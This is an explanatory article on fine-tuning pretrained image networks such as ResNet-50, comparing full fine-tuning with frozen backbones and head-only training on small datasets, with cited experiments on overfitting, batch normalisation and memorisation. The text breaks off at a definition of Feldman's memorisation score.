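# Overfitting when fine-tuning on small datasets, and why freezing pretrained layers can generalise better

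## Pretrained networks, frozen layers and small datasets

Transfer learning means taking a neural network already trained on one large dataset and adapting it to a different task, usually one with far fewer labelled examples. It is standard practice in image classification, where someone who wants a program to sort bird species or spot faulty parts may have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled photographs. A large network that starts from random weights tends to do badly on so few. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a small demonstration with 2,000 training photographs, half of them showing hot dogs. After five passes over them, a network that started from pretrained weights classified 91.9% of the test images correctly, against 84.3% for an identical network that started from random weights.

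Someone fine-tuning a pretrained network can update every weight, or freeze nearly all of them at their pretrained values and train only the last layer. Updating every weight is strictly more flexible, but on small datasets it sometimes produces a worse classifier. The choice also affects privacy, because it changes how easily an outsider can work out which images were used in training.

### Backbone and head

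A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights, across its input. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position, and its output is a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The next layer takes all of these maps as input, so later layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

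*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers of weights that researchers still use as a standard test case. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies one convolution with 64 filters, followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with three convolutions in each block. Each block adds its input to its output, which makes a deep network much easier to train. The feature maps shrink from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, while their number grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages each of the last 2,048 maps over its 49 positions, which reduces the image to a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.

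Everything up to that point is the backbone, which turns an image into features. The fiftieth layer is the head. It computes a score for each class by multiplying each of the 2,048 features by its own weight, then adding the products and a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, write the whole model as $f(x) = h_\phi(b_\theta(x))$, where $b$ is the backbone with weights $\theta$ and $h$ is the head with weights $\phi$.

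The backbone is much larger than the head. The *resnet50* page in the documentation for the software library PyTorch lists 25,557,032 weights for the version with 1,000 classes. The head has 2,048 × 1,000 weights plus 1,000 constants, or 2,049,000 in total, which leaves 23,508,032 in the backbone.

### What pretraining leaves in the weights

Training from scratch begins with random weights. The network computes class probabilities for a batch of labelled images, and a loss function grades them. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over the batch, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

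$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. He and colleagues repeated this step up to 600,000 times, with 256 images in each batch, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which are photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. That is up to about 120 passes over the training images.

A network learns its features through training updates, and its early layers learn much the same features every time. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, point out that the first layer of almost any network trained on natural images ends up with filters that respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. This happens so reliably across datasets and training objectives that researchers suspect a software bug when they find anything else. By contrast, each output of the last layer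 represents one particular class, so that layer's weights are of little use for any other task. Features change from general to specific somewhere between the first and last layers.

The pretrained weights are worth reusing, except for those in the head. An ImageNet head has outputs for tench, goldfish, great white shark and 997 other classes, so someone with a different set of classes replaces it with a new head that has one output for each of their classes and random or zero starting weights.

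### One example, three ways to adapt it

Suppose the target dataset has 100 classes and 10 labelled images of each, or 1,000 images in total. The number of training images per class is called the number of shots, written $S$, so this is a 10-shot problem. The new head for ResNet-50 has 2,048 × 100 + 100 = 204,900 weights. The next choice is which weights gradient descent will update. Freezing a layer means keeping its pretrained weights fixed while other layers train.

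| Option | What training updates | Trainable weights | Per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only training | the new head | 204,900 | about 205 |
| Freezing the lower layers (here, all but the last stage) | the last nine convolutional layers and the head | 15,169,636 | about 15,170 |
| Full fine-tuning | everything | 23,712,932 | about 23,713 |

Head-only training, often called linear probing, freezes the entire backbone. The features of the 1,000 images then never change, so a program can compute them once, store them and fit the head to the stored vectors. Fitting the head is logistic regression, whose loss has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Head-only training takes little compute, and researchers often use it just to find out how good a set of features is.

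Its weakness is that the features have to be good enough already. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of ways to adapt large pretrained models to medical scans, includes a test in which head-only training came last of all the strategies, with a validation AUC of 59.5%. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.)

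Full fine-tuning updates every weight by gradient descent on the 1,000 images, with the backbone starting at its pretrained values $\theta_0$ and the head starting from a new initialisation. Practitioners usually give the backbone a smaller learning rate because they consider its weights already useful; the recipe in Dive into Deep Learning makes the head's rate ten times larger. Apart from that, the pretraining data affects training only through the starting point. The loss is computed only on the 1,000 new images, and it has no term that keeps the backbone near $\theta_0$ unless someone adds one.

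Partial options between the two keep the lower layers fixed and train the upper ones, with the cutoff at varying depths. The number of frozen layers can be a misleading guide to how many weights are frozen. In a ResNet-50, the weights are concentrated near the top, where the layers have the most feature maps. The last stage has nine of the backbone's 49 main convolutional layers but about 64% of its weights, so freezing the first 40 layers fixes only a little over a third of the weights.

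The frozen set can also grow during training. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) describes a scheme that freezes another group of layers at each of several steps. On CATARACTS, a dataset of eye-surgery videos, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached a mean AUC of 96.78, compared with 94.43 for full fine-tuning.

Many ResNets contain normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values that pass through them. These averages are not weights, and in common software they keep adjusting to the new images unless the programmer turns this off. A backbone described as frozen may therefore still change slightly.

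The usual advice is to freeze pretrained layers when the target dataset is small and the network is large, which Yosinski and colleagues described as common practice in 2014. Freezing is still used with much larger models. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on a family of image models, evaluates its 7-billion-weight flagship with the backbone frozen unless it states otherwise, and concludes that fine-tuning is not necessary for strong performance. That finding comes from a model with unusually good features, though, and the medical result above shows that features can be good for one task and poor for another.

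### Fitting the training images and classifying new ones

Researchers estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images by testing it on images held back from training, because its accuracy on the training images is a poor guide. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new images of the same kind. A model with a large gap has overfitted, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter describes as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. The chapter adds that, for a given model, fewer training examples make overfitting more likely and more severe.

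A model that classifies every training image correctly is interpolating. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes this as normal for deep networks, many of which still do well on new data, although older statistical intuition treats it as a warning sign. Once training accuracy is 100%, the generalisation gap equals the error rate on new images, so the model can improve only by narrowing that gap.

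Tobaben and colleagues tested a setup very close to the running example. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the 1,000-class ImageNet, and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Their models with enough capacity reached nearly 100% training accuracy at every number of shots (training images per class). At 10 shots, test accuracy was 59.7% with full fine-tuning and 62.8% with head-only training. If both fitted the training set perfectly, their generalisation gaps were about 40 and 37 percentage points.

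Head-only training led by only three points at 10 shots. Over three runs, the 95% interval was ±9.9 points for full fine-tuning and ±1.4 for head-only training, so these runs alone cannot settle which method is better on average at that size, though they suggest that full fine-tuning is much less predictable. At 25 shots, full fine-tuning was ahead, 71.9% to 69.6%, and the intervals were narrow enough not to overlap.

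All of these figures apply to in-distribution test sets, whose images come from the same source as the target dataset. An out-of-distribution test set has images from a different source, such as another photo collection showing the same kinds of object. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes. It classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 82% of the images in STL, a different collection with nearly the same classes.

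### The puzzle

Full fine-tuning can do worse on new images than head-only training, even though it can in principle produce every classifier that head-only training can. Head-only training searches over heads $\phi$ with the backbone fixed at $\theta_0$, while full fine-tuning searches over every pair $(\theta, \phi)$, including those with $\theta = \theta_0$. The best classifier within reach of full fine-tuning is therefore at least as good as the best within reach of head-only training, whether measured on the training images or on new ones.

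A network with more possible solutions can still do worse than one with fewer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports that a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, although the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed the result through its extra layers unchanged. The deeper network had higher *training* error because gradient descent was failing to find a good fit, which the shortcut connections in ResNets fixed. Fine-tuning on a small dataset has a different problem, since the network fits the training images easily and does poorly only on new ones.

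Freezing the pretrained layers probably doesn't prevent a perfect fit in the running example, which has 1,000 training images, 10 per class, and 2,048 features, so that may not be why freezing helps. If the 1,000 feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a linear head can reproduce any labelling of the images, right or wrong. Full fine-tuning and head-only training can therefore probably both reach 100% training accuracy, but they differ in their predictions on other images. With more data and a harder transfer task, freezing can prevent a perfect fit. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Tobaben and colleagues found that head-only models stopped fitting their training images perfectly beyond 100 images per class.

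The same effect appears in *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to train on. It compares head-only training with full fine-tuning of an OpenCLIP encoder, which was pretrained to match images with captions. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a few common classes and many rare ones, full fine-tuning scored 3 to 8 points lower at a selection size of 200. The fine-tuning settings were fixed before any run, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

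Scarce data cannot fully explain why freezing pretrained layers can generalise better. Across ten pairs of datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than head-only training in-distribution but 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution. One of the training sets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images. With a larger target dataset, full fine-tuning may be more accurate on images of the same kind and still be less accurate on others.

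A thousand labels are far too few to determine 23.7 million weights. A vast number of weight settings classify all 1,000 training images correctly and have almost the same training loss, but they give different predictions for new images. The setting that gradient descent reaches, and therefore how well the model generalises, depends on the starting weights and on which weights are trained.

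## The early experiments behind the advice to freeze layers

By 2017 universities were teaching the advice as a rule. Virginia Tech's *Lecture 04 Supervised Pretraining* recommends training only a linear classifier on the network's features if the new dataset is small and similar to the original one, and fine-tuning the full network if it is large and similar. The experiments behind the rule, mostly from 2013 and 2014, show that frozen features work well on small datasets, but not that they work better than fine-tuned ones.

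### Fixed features and a linear classifier

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, expected a large convolutional network to overfit dramatically if trained on only a few labelled images, so they trained one on ImageNet and then froze its weights. The network had the same design as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. For each new task they did head-only training, using the output of one of the last hidden layers as the features.

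On Caltech-101, a collection of about a hundred object categories, the frozen features gave 86.9% accuracy with 30 training images per class and 33.0% with one. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, had reached 84.3% with 30 images per class. On a dataset of bird species, the frozen features reached 58.75%, compared with 56.78% for the best specialised method, and on SUN-397, which has 397 kinds of scene, they reached 40.9%, compared with 38.0%. The older methods did not use ImageNet, so some of the advantage presumably comes from the extra million or so labelled images.

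Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, did the same on more tasks with OverFeat, a larger network that produced 4,096 features per image. A linear classifier trained on frozen OverFeat features reached 53.3% accuracy on 200 bird species, with about 30 training images of each, and 74.7% on 102 kinds of flower. The best methods that used no pretrained network did better, at 56.8% and 80.7%. The frozen features beat them, with 61.8% and 86.8%, only after Razavian and colleagues added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. The same changes raised accuracy on 67 kinds of indoor scene from 58.4% to 69.0%, compared with 64.0% for the best competing method.

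Neither group compared frozen features with fine-tuned ones, and both thought fine-tuning would probably do better. Donahue and colleagues wrote that anyone who wanted the best possible result might train the whole network. Razavian and colleagues made the same guess and passed on a result from another group, Girshick and colleagues, for finding objects in photographs. Off-the-shelf features had given a mean average precision of 46.2 on that task, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.1. (Mean average precision scores how well a system ranks correct answers above wrong ones, averaged over classes, with 100 as the maximum.)

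### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

In 2014 Yosinski and colleagues measured how well the features in each layer of a network transfer. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. The network trained on B classified 62.5% of its test images correctly. They then copied the first $n$ layers of one of these networks into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They did this for every $n$ from 1 to 7 and repeated it over four random splits.

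There were four versions of the new network, depending on where the copied layers came from and whether they went on learning.

| Copied layers from | During training on B | Accuracy compared with the original B network |
|---|---|---|
| B (control) | frozen | equal for $n$ = 1 and 2, lower in the middle, worst at 4 and 5, nearly equal again at 6 and 7 |
| B (control) | trained | about equal for every $n$ |
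| A | frozen | almost equal for $n$ = 1 and 2, slightly lower at 3, clearly lower from 4 to 7 |
| A | trained | higher for every $n$, by 1.6% on average |

In the control with frozen layers, Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers from a network already trained on the same task, so those layers could not have been too specialised for a different one. Accuracy still fell when they froze the layers up to layer 4 or 5 and retrained the rest from random weights. They attributed the drop to co-adaptation, meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another during the original training in ways that the upper layers could not recover alone. The drop disappeared when they let the copied layers keep training too.

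The control separates two causes of the drop in the transferred networks' performance. Broken co-adaptation accounted for most of it at layers 3 to 5, while at layers 6 and 7 it came mostly from specificity, meaning that the features had become specialised for the classes in A. Head-only training corresponds to $n$ = 7, where co-adaptation hardly matters and the main risk is that the features suit the old classes better than the new ones.

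That risk depends on how different the tasks are. Random halves of ImageNet resemble each other because the dataset has clusters of related classes. For instance, it has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets about six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. With all the copied layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25% on this split, against 8% for the random halves. Features from the distant task were still better than random filters. A network with three or more layers of frozen random filters performed close to chance.

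Yosinski and colleagues were most surprised that networks whose transferred layers kept learning beat the one trained on B from the start. The gain was 1.6% on average, and 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain it, because these networks also beat control networks that had trained for just as long, by 1.4% and 1.7% respectively. The pretrained weights still helped after 450,000 further training steps on a target dataset of 645,000 images.

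### From large datasets to small ones

Yosinski and colleagues called freezing common practice for small datasets and gave the risk of overfitting as the reason. This was a reasonable expectation, but their transfer experiments didn't test it. Their target datasets had about 1,290 images per class, compared with 10 per class in the earlier 1,000-image example. At that size, copied layers that were fine-tuned did better than those that were frozen.

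In the paper's supplement, Yosinski and colleagues trained networks on datasets as small as one image per class, but they started from random weights. Accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes fell from 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per class to 38.4% with 250, and was below 0.5% with 100 or fewer. They attributed the failures from 5 to 100 images per class to poor convergence, so these runs provide little evidence about overfitting and none about whether pretrained weights should stay frozen.

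The layer-by-layer results are also difficult to carry over to small datasets because AlexNet, like a ResNet-50, has most of its weights near the top. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues, 2014) gives AlexNet's size as about 60 million weights, of which only about 5 million are in the convolutional layers. Freezing all five convolutional layers, as in the experiment with $n$ = 5, would still leave more than 50 million weights to fit.

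Azizpour and colleagues also compared frozen features with fine-tuning, which the earlier feature papers had not done. They fitted a linear classifier to frozen features from a network of AlexNet's size and tested both approaches on three fairly small datasets. Fine-tuning did better on all three, scoring 66.3% against 65.9% on indoor scenes, 66.4% against 62.9% on birds, and 91.4% against 90.4% on flowers. They concluded that fine-tuning on a relatively small dataset is "always at least marginally helpful" if one selects the settings carefully. Three datasets are weak evidence for "always", and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.4-point gain on indoor scenes could be noise. The 3.5-point gain on birds is less likely to be noise, but that dataset has about 30 images per class, three times as many as a 10-shot problem.

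They also found that the best layer to take frozen features from depends on the task. The last layer, which gives scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, worked best for recognising everyday objects whose classes are in ImageNet. Layer 7 was best for indoor scenes, and layer 6 was best for most tasks further from ImageNet, such as telling bird species apart or finding other photographs of the same building. This fits the earlier measurements by Yosinski and colleagues, which showed that features become more specific to the original task in later layers.

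Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Yosinski's results. They argued that because freezing had generally hurt performance, it is better with a small dataset to adjust all the layers a little than a few layers a lot. This too is an inference from experiments on large datasets. Their own tests, on the 5,011 training images of the object dataset VOC 2007, evaluated ways to set the initial weights and did not compare freezing with fine-tuning.

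Their paper is more useful in showing that a layer can be close to frozen without anyone choosing to freeze it. Suppose two successive layers have a ReLU between them, which replaces negative values with zero. If the weights and constants of the lower layer are multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$ and the weights of the upper layer are divided by $\alpha$, the network computes the same function, but the lower layer's gradient is $\alpha$ times smaller and its weights are $\alpha$ times larger. The relative change in that layer at each training step is therefore $\alpha^2$ times smaller. With $\alpha = 10$, the lower layer learns at a hundredth of its former relative speed and the upper one a hundred times faster. Krähenbühl and colleagues proposed rescaling the weights before training so that all layers change at about the same relative rate. Two fine-tuning runs with the same learning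 rate can thus differ considerably in how much they change each layer, which could account for some of the disagreement between early results.

### Freezing only the lower layers

If the first layers are general and the last ones specific, a sensible compromise is to freeze the first and tune the last. *Factors in Finetuning Deep Model for object detection* (2016) tested this on GoogLeNet, which has 11 modules. Mean average precision was 33.0% with all 11 frozen and 40.3% with all 11 tuned. Freezing only the lowest five also gave 40.3%, so tuning them neither helped nor hurt. Freezing the lowest eight lowered precision by only 0.7 points, although those modules account for 80% of the network's arithmetic.

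Shermin, Teng and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Transfer Learning with ImageNet Trained Classification Layer*, did find some harm from tuning the earliest layers. They added a new layer on top of a pretrained AlexNet and unfroze the network from the top down, one layer at a time. Using three quarters of the bird dataset for training, or about 44 images per class, they got 66.3% accuracy when they tuned only the top pretrained layer and the new ones. Accuracy rose to 70.9% with only the first two convolutional layers frozen, then fell to 69.2% when those were tuned as well. On Caltech-256, a larger set of object categories, this last step lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They suspect that training on a small dataset makes noisy changes to generic filters that were already good. The differences are small and not backed by repeated runs, but they are in the same direction for nearly all the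 versions of the network that they tried.

How many layers to freeze depends on how similar the pretraining and target datasets are. This is hard to study with real images because two real datasets usually differ in their labels as well. In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) made artificial copies of CIFAR-10. The crudest copy matched only the average image of each class. The next also matched how pixels vary together, and the best came from a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the original pictures. They pretrained a network on each copy, then transferred it to the real CIFAR-10 with 384 training images per class. After pretraining on the crudest copy, it was best to train the whole network from scratch. The better the copy, the more layers were worth freezing. The best number of layers to freeze fell as the target dataset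 grew.

Gerace and colleagues transferred a network pretrained on ImageNet to breast cancer images. Freezing the right number of layers with 5,000 images per class did about as well as training only the head with ten times as many. However, they gave every unfrozen layer new random weights instead of continuing from the pretrained ones, so their experiment compared keeping a layer with discarding it. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two, and a layer that isn't worth freezing may still be a good starting point.

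According to the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), freezing lower layers may work better in limited cases, where the target dataset is small and the source and target tasks are extremely similar.

In one early experiment, freezing the entire feature extractor worked much better than training it, though not because data was scarce. In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017) trained object detectors on computer-rendered pictures, whose labels cost nothing, for use on real photographs. When they trained the whole detector on rendered pictures, its mean average precision on real photographs was 0.374 with one camera and zero with another. When they froze the feature extractor at weights learned from real photographs, the scores rose to 0.725 and 0.617, compared with 0.764 and 0.719 for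 training on real images. Freezing only part of the extractor gave lower scores than freezing all of it, as did unfreezing it late in training, even after 1.2 million steps. The training and test images came from different sources, so features that adapted to the training images became worse for the test images.

### Doubts about the first layers

All these schemes for partial freezing assume that the layers nearest the image are the safest to keep. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, questioned this after fine-tuning a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on twelve datasets that included drawings, satellite pictures and ultrasound scans. They measured the transferability of a layer by how far its weights had to travel:

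$$T = \frac{D(\theta_{\text{random}}, \theta_{\text{tuned}})}{D(\theta_{\text{pretrained}}, \theta_{\text{tuned}})}$$

$D$ is the average absolute difference between two sets of weights. If $T$ is above 1, the pretrained weights started closer to the final weights than random weights would have. On nearly every dataset, $T$ was low for the first layers, rose, and then fell again towards the top. Under the older view, $T$ would fall steadily from the first layer to the last. The first layer was never the most transferable.

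This conflicts less with Yosinski's results than it seems. Chen and colleagues measured how much a layer changes during fine-tuning, whereas Yosinski and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops if the layer is frozen. A layer might change a lot even if freezing it would barely reduce accuracy. Still, both of Yosinski's tasks used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the edge and colour filters in the first layers processed the same kind of image in both. Ultrasound scans and very small images have different local patterns, so the first layers plausibly do need to adapt to them.

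In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues tuned a single block of a network on a small labelled dataset and froze everything else, including the blocks above it. The target data differed from the original data in a particular respect, such as added blur and noise, different subtypes within the same classes, or changed labels. The best block to tune depended on the kind of change.

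| What changed | Best part to tune alone | Accuracy | Accuracy tuning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruption | first block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of the same 30 classes | a middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with its labels in reverse order | last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | the layer that takes in the image | 95.6% | 92.3% |

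The advantage of the first block on corrupted images appeared with as little as one image per class and shrank as the target data grew. The results apply less directly to a new task, because in all of these tests the network had already trained on a closely related version of the same problem and so had a working head. Someone with 100 new classes has a head with random weights and must train it whatever else they freeze. They could still unfreeze the first block along with the head, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that combination.

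A two-layer network shows why the best layer to tune depends on how the data has changed. Let $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where $B$ holds the weights of the first layer, $v$ those of the last, and $\phi$ is ReLU. Suppose the network fits the original data perfectly, and the new inputs are $x' = Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$, with the same labels. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly, because $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. Changing only $v$ may not be enough, because the old first layer may discard information in the new inputs that is needed to predict the labels. If instead the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by $t$, then replacing $v$ with $tv$ solves the problem, and tuning only the first layer may fail. For example, if all the weights in $v$ are positive, the network can't produce a negative output whatever $B$ is, so it can't handle $t = -1$.

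Lee and colleagues also proved that tuning every layer can be worse than tuning only the right one. Their proof uses a case with few target examples and a simplified network without $\phi$. Tuning the first layer, $B$, alone reaches zero error on new data, while full fine-tuning has a higher error throughout training. The target data contain a few input directions that were missing from the original data. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ as well as $B$ to fit them, and the new $v$ no longer matches $B$ in directions that the small training set happens not to cover. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

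Nobody knows in advance which layer to tune. The most reliable method Lee and colleagues found was to tune each block in turn and keep the one that did best on held-out target images, which takes several training runs and extra labelled images. They also tried a rule that needs only one run. It compares the size of each layer's gradient with the size of its weights, and gives layers with a relatively large gradient a higher learning rate. This rule reached 81.4% accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about halfway between tuning everything and tuning the best block, and it matched or beat full fine-tuning across the seven main datasets.

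## How fine-tuning memorises a small dataset

A ResNet-50 has about 20 weights per training image when trained on ImageNet, and about 23,700 per image when fully fine-tuned on the running example's 1,000 images. The network needs very little of that flexibility to classify all 1,000 images correctly, and gradient descent keeps updating the weights after it does.

### Training after the last mistake

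Tobaben and colleagues start the new head at zero. With 100 classes, every class then begins with a probability of 0.01 and every image with a loss of $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Write $z_c$ for the head's score for class $c$, $p_c$ for the probability that softmax makes of it, and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of the loss on one image is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

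where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each step therefore raises the correct class's score in proportion to $1 - p_y$. Softmax never outputs exactly 1, so this gradient never quite vanishes.

An image counts as correctly classified when its own class has the highest probability, which can happen at $p_y = 0.3$, where the loss is still 1.2. Raising $p_y$ to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11, and raising it to 0.99 cuts it to 0.01, with no change in training accuracy. Once the head classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its weights and biases by the same number above 1 lowers the loss on every image. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite weights, and it keeps falling until someone stops the training or adds a penalty on large weights.

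The hard images dominate the later updates. Suppose nine of the ten training photographs of bees show a bee on a flower, and the tenth shows one on a car windscreen. Pretrained features probably place the nine close together, so after a few passes they might have $p_y = 0.99$ while the tenth has $p_y = 0.2$. The factor $1 - p_y$ is then 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.8 for the tenth, so the tenth's gradient on the "bee" score is 80 times as large as each of the others'.

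Full fine-tuning passes that gradient down into the backbone. The gradient with respect to the image's feature vector is $\sum_c (p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y])\,w_c$, where $w_c$ holds the head's weights for class $c$, and the chain rule passes it to every filter below. While the head is still at zero, this sum is zero, so the first step changes only the head. Any change to the filters that separates the windscreen photograph from the other 999 images lowers the loss. The filters could use the outline of the bee, the reflection in the glass or a quirk of the camera, and the training set has no second bee on a windscreen to show which of them matters. After enough passes through the training set, the filters respond partly to details of single photographs, and a new picture with a similar reflection may get too high a score for "bee".

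### Batch normalisation on small batches

In many ResNets, the normalisation layers make the features of one training image depend on the others in its batch. These batch-normalisation layers shift and rescale each feature map:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. At test time they come from running averages, which typically keep 90% of the old value and add 10% of the new one after each training batch.

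In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, varying how many images they used to compute each batch-normalisation mean and variance. With the usual running averages at test time, the error on new images was 23.7% with 32 images and 35.5% with two. Replacing these with averages computed from 10,000 images lowered the errors to 23.5% and 32.0%. Testing the two-image network with statistics from two images, as in training, removed roughly another 6.5 points, so most of the extra error came from the mismatch between training and testing. These networks had over a million training images. With only 1,000, batches of 32 are still possible, but each pass provides only about 31 batches for updating the averages, and high-resolution images often require smaller batches.

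A network can also overfit by using information from the other images in its batch. Wu and Johnson repeated an experiment in which every batch of 32 contained two images from each of 16 classes, so each image had one partner with the same label. The network learned to use the partner's effect on the batch statistics, and tests on ordinary batches showed severe overfitting. Few-shot training that fills its batches class by class could have the same problem.

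One remedy is to freeze the means and variances too. When Wu and Johnson did this for the last 20 of 100 passes through the training data, the network that had normalised over two images at a time ended with an error of 25.2%. With larger batches, freezing them did slightly worse than not freezing them. The old means and variances can also be wrong for new kinds of image. An ImageNet network misclassified 40.8% of images with altered contrast, and recomputing only its means and variances on 1,000 such images cut that to 33.1%.

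For fine-tuning on small datasets, Kou, You and colleagues proposed in *Stochastic Normalization* that training should switch at random between using batch statistics and running averages to normalise. The running averages start from their pretraining values, which helps to limit overfitting, according to *Deep transfer learning for image classification*.

Batch normalisation can't explain the overfitting that Tobaben and colleagues measured, though, because their ResNet-50 uses group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image.

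### Training accuracy at every number of shots

Tobaben and colleagues also plotted training and test accuracy from 1 to 500 images per class for ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.8 million weights in its backbone. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another.) Training accuracy stayed close to 100% in models with enough capacity, but test accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on the number of shots:

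| Images per class | CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, head only | SVHN, full fine-tuning | SVHN, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 28.4 | 23.5 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 63.0 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 38.8 |
| 500 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 94.2 | 52.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap under full fine-tuning shrank from about 22 points at 5 images per class to about 7 at 500, while training accuracy barely changed. On SVHN, a model trained with 5 images per class can fit its 50 training images and still classify new digits little better than random guessing. Some of these averages are rough, with a 95% interval of ±22.9 points over three runs for full fine-tuning on SVHN with 10 images per class.

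### How a frozen backbone can still memorise

Even with the backbone frozen, the linear head can memorise details of individual images when there are few images compared with features, as in the running example. A short calculation gives the limit.

Suppose there are $n$ images with $d$ features each. Let $X$ be the $n \times (d + 1)$ matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, with a column of ones added for the head's constant. If $n \le d + 1$ and the images are in general position, the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so $Xw = t$ has a solution $w$ for any list of targets $t$. For each class, we can set the target to $+1$ for images with that label and $-1$ for the rest, then solve for the class's weights. Each image then scores highest for its labelled class, even if the labels are random.

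For a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the guarantee holds for up to 2,049 images. With 100 classes, that allows at most 20 images per class.

The capacity doesn't vanish at once. A linear classifier can produce

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

of the $2^n$ ways to divide $n$ points in general position into two classes. This is all of them up to $n = d + 1$, exactly half at $n = 2(d+1)$, and a vanishing share well beyond that. For 2,048 features the halfway mark is 4,098 images. Real labels are easier to fit than random ones if the features already separate the classes, so a head may go on fitting larger datasets than the formula suggests.

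This count is consistent with the point at which head-only models stopped fitting SVHN perfectly. ViT-B gives 768 features per image, which guarantees a perfect fit up to 769 images and puts the halfway mark at 1,538. The head fitted 1,000 SVHN images perfectly, but not 2,500, the next size up. The pretrained features contain little information about digits, as the 38.8% test accuracy at 100 shots shows, so the labels were nearly arbitrary with respect to those features.

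### A score for memorisation

Perfect training accuracy alone doesn't show that a model memorised anything, since a model that had learned the task perfectly would have it too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that separates the two cases. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $D$ and its $i$-th example, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

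$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(D^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

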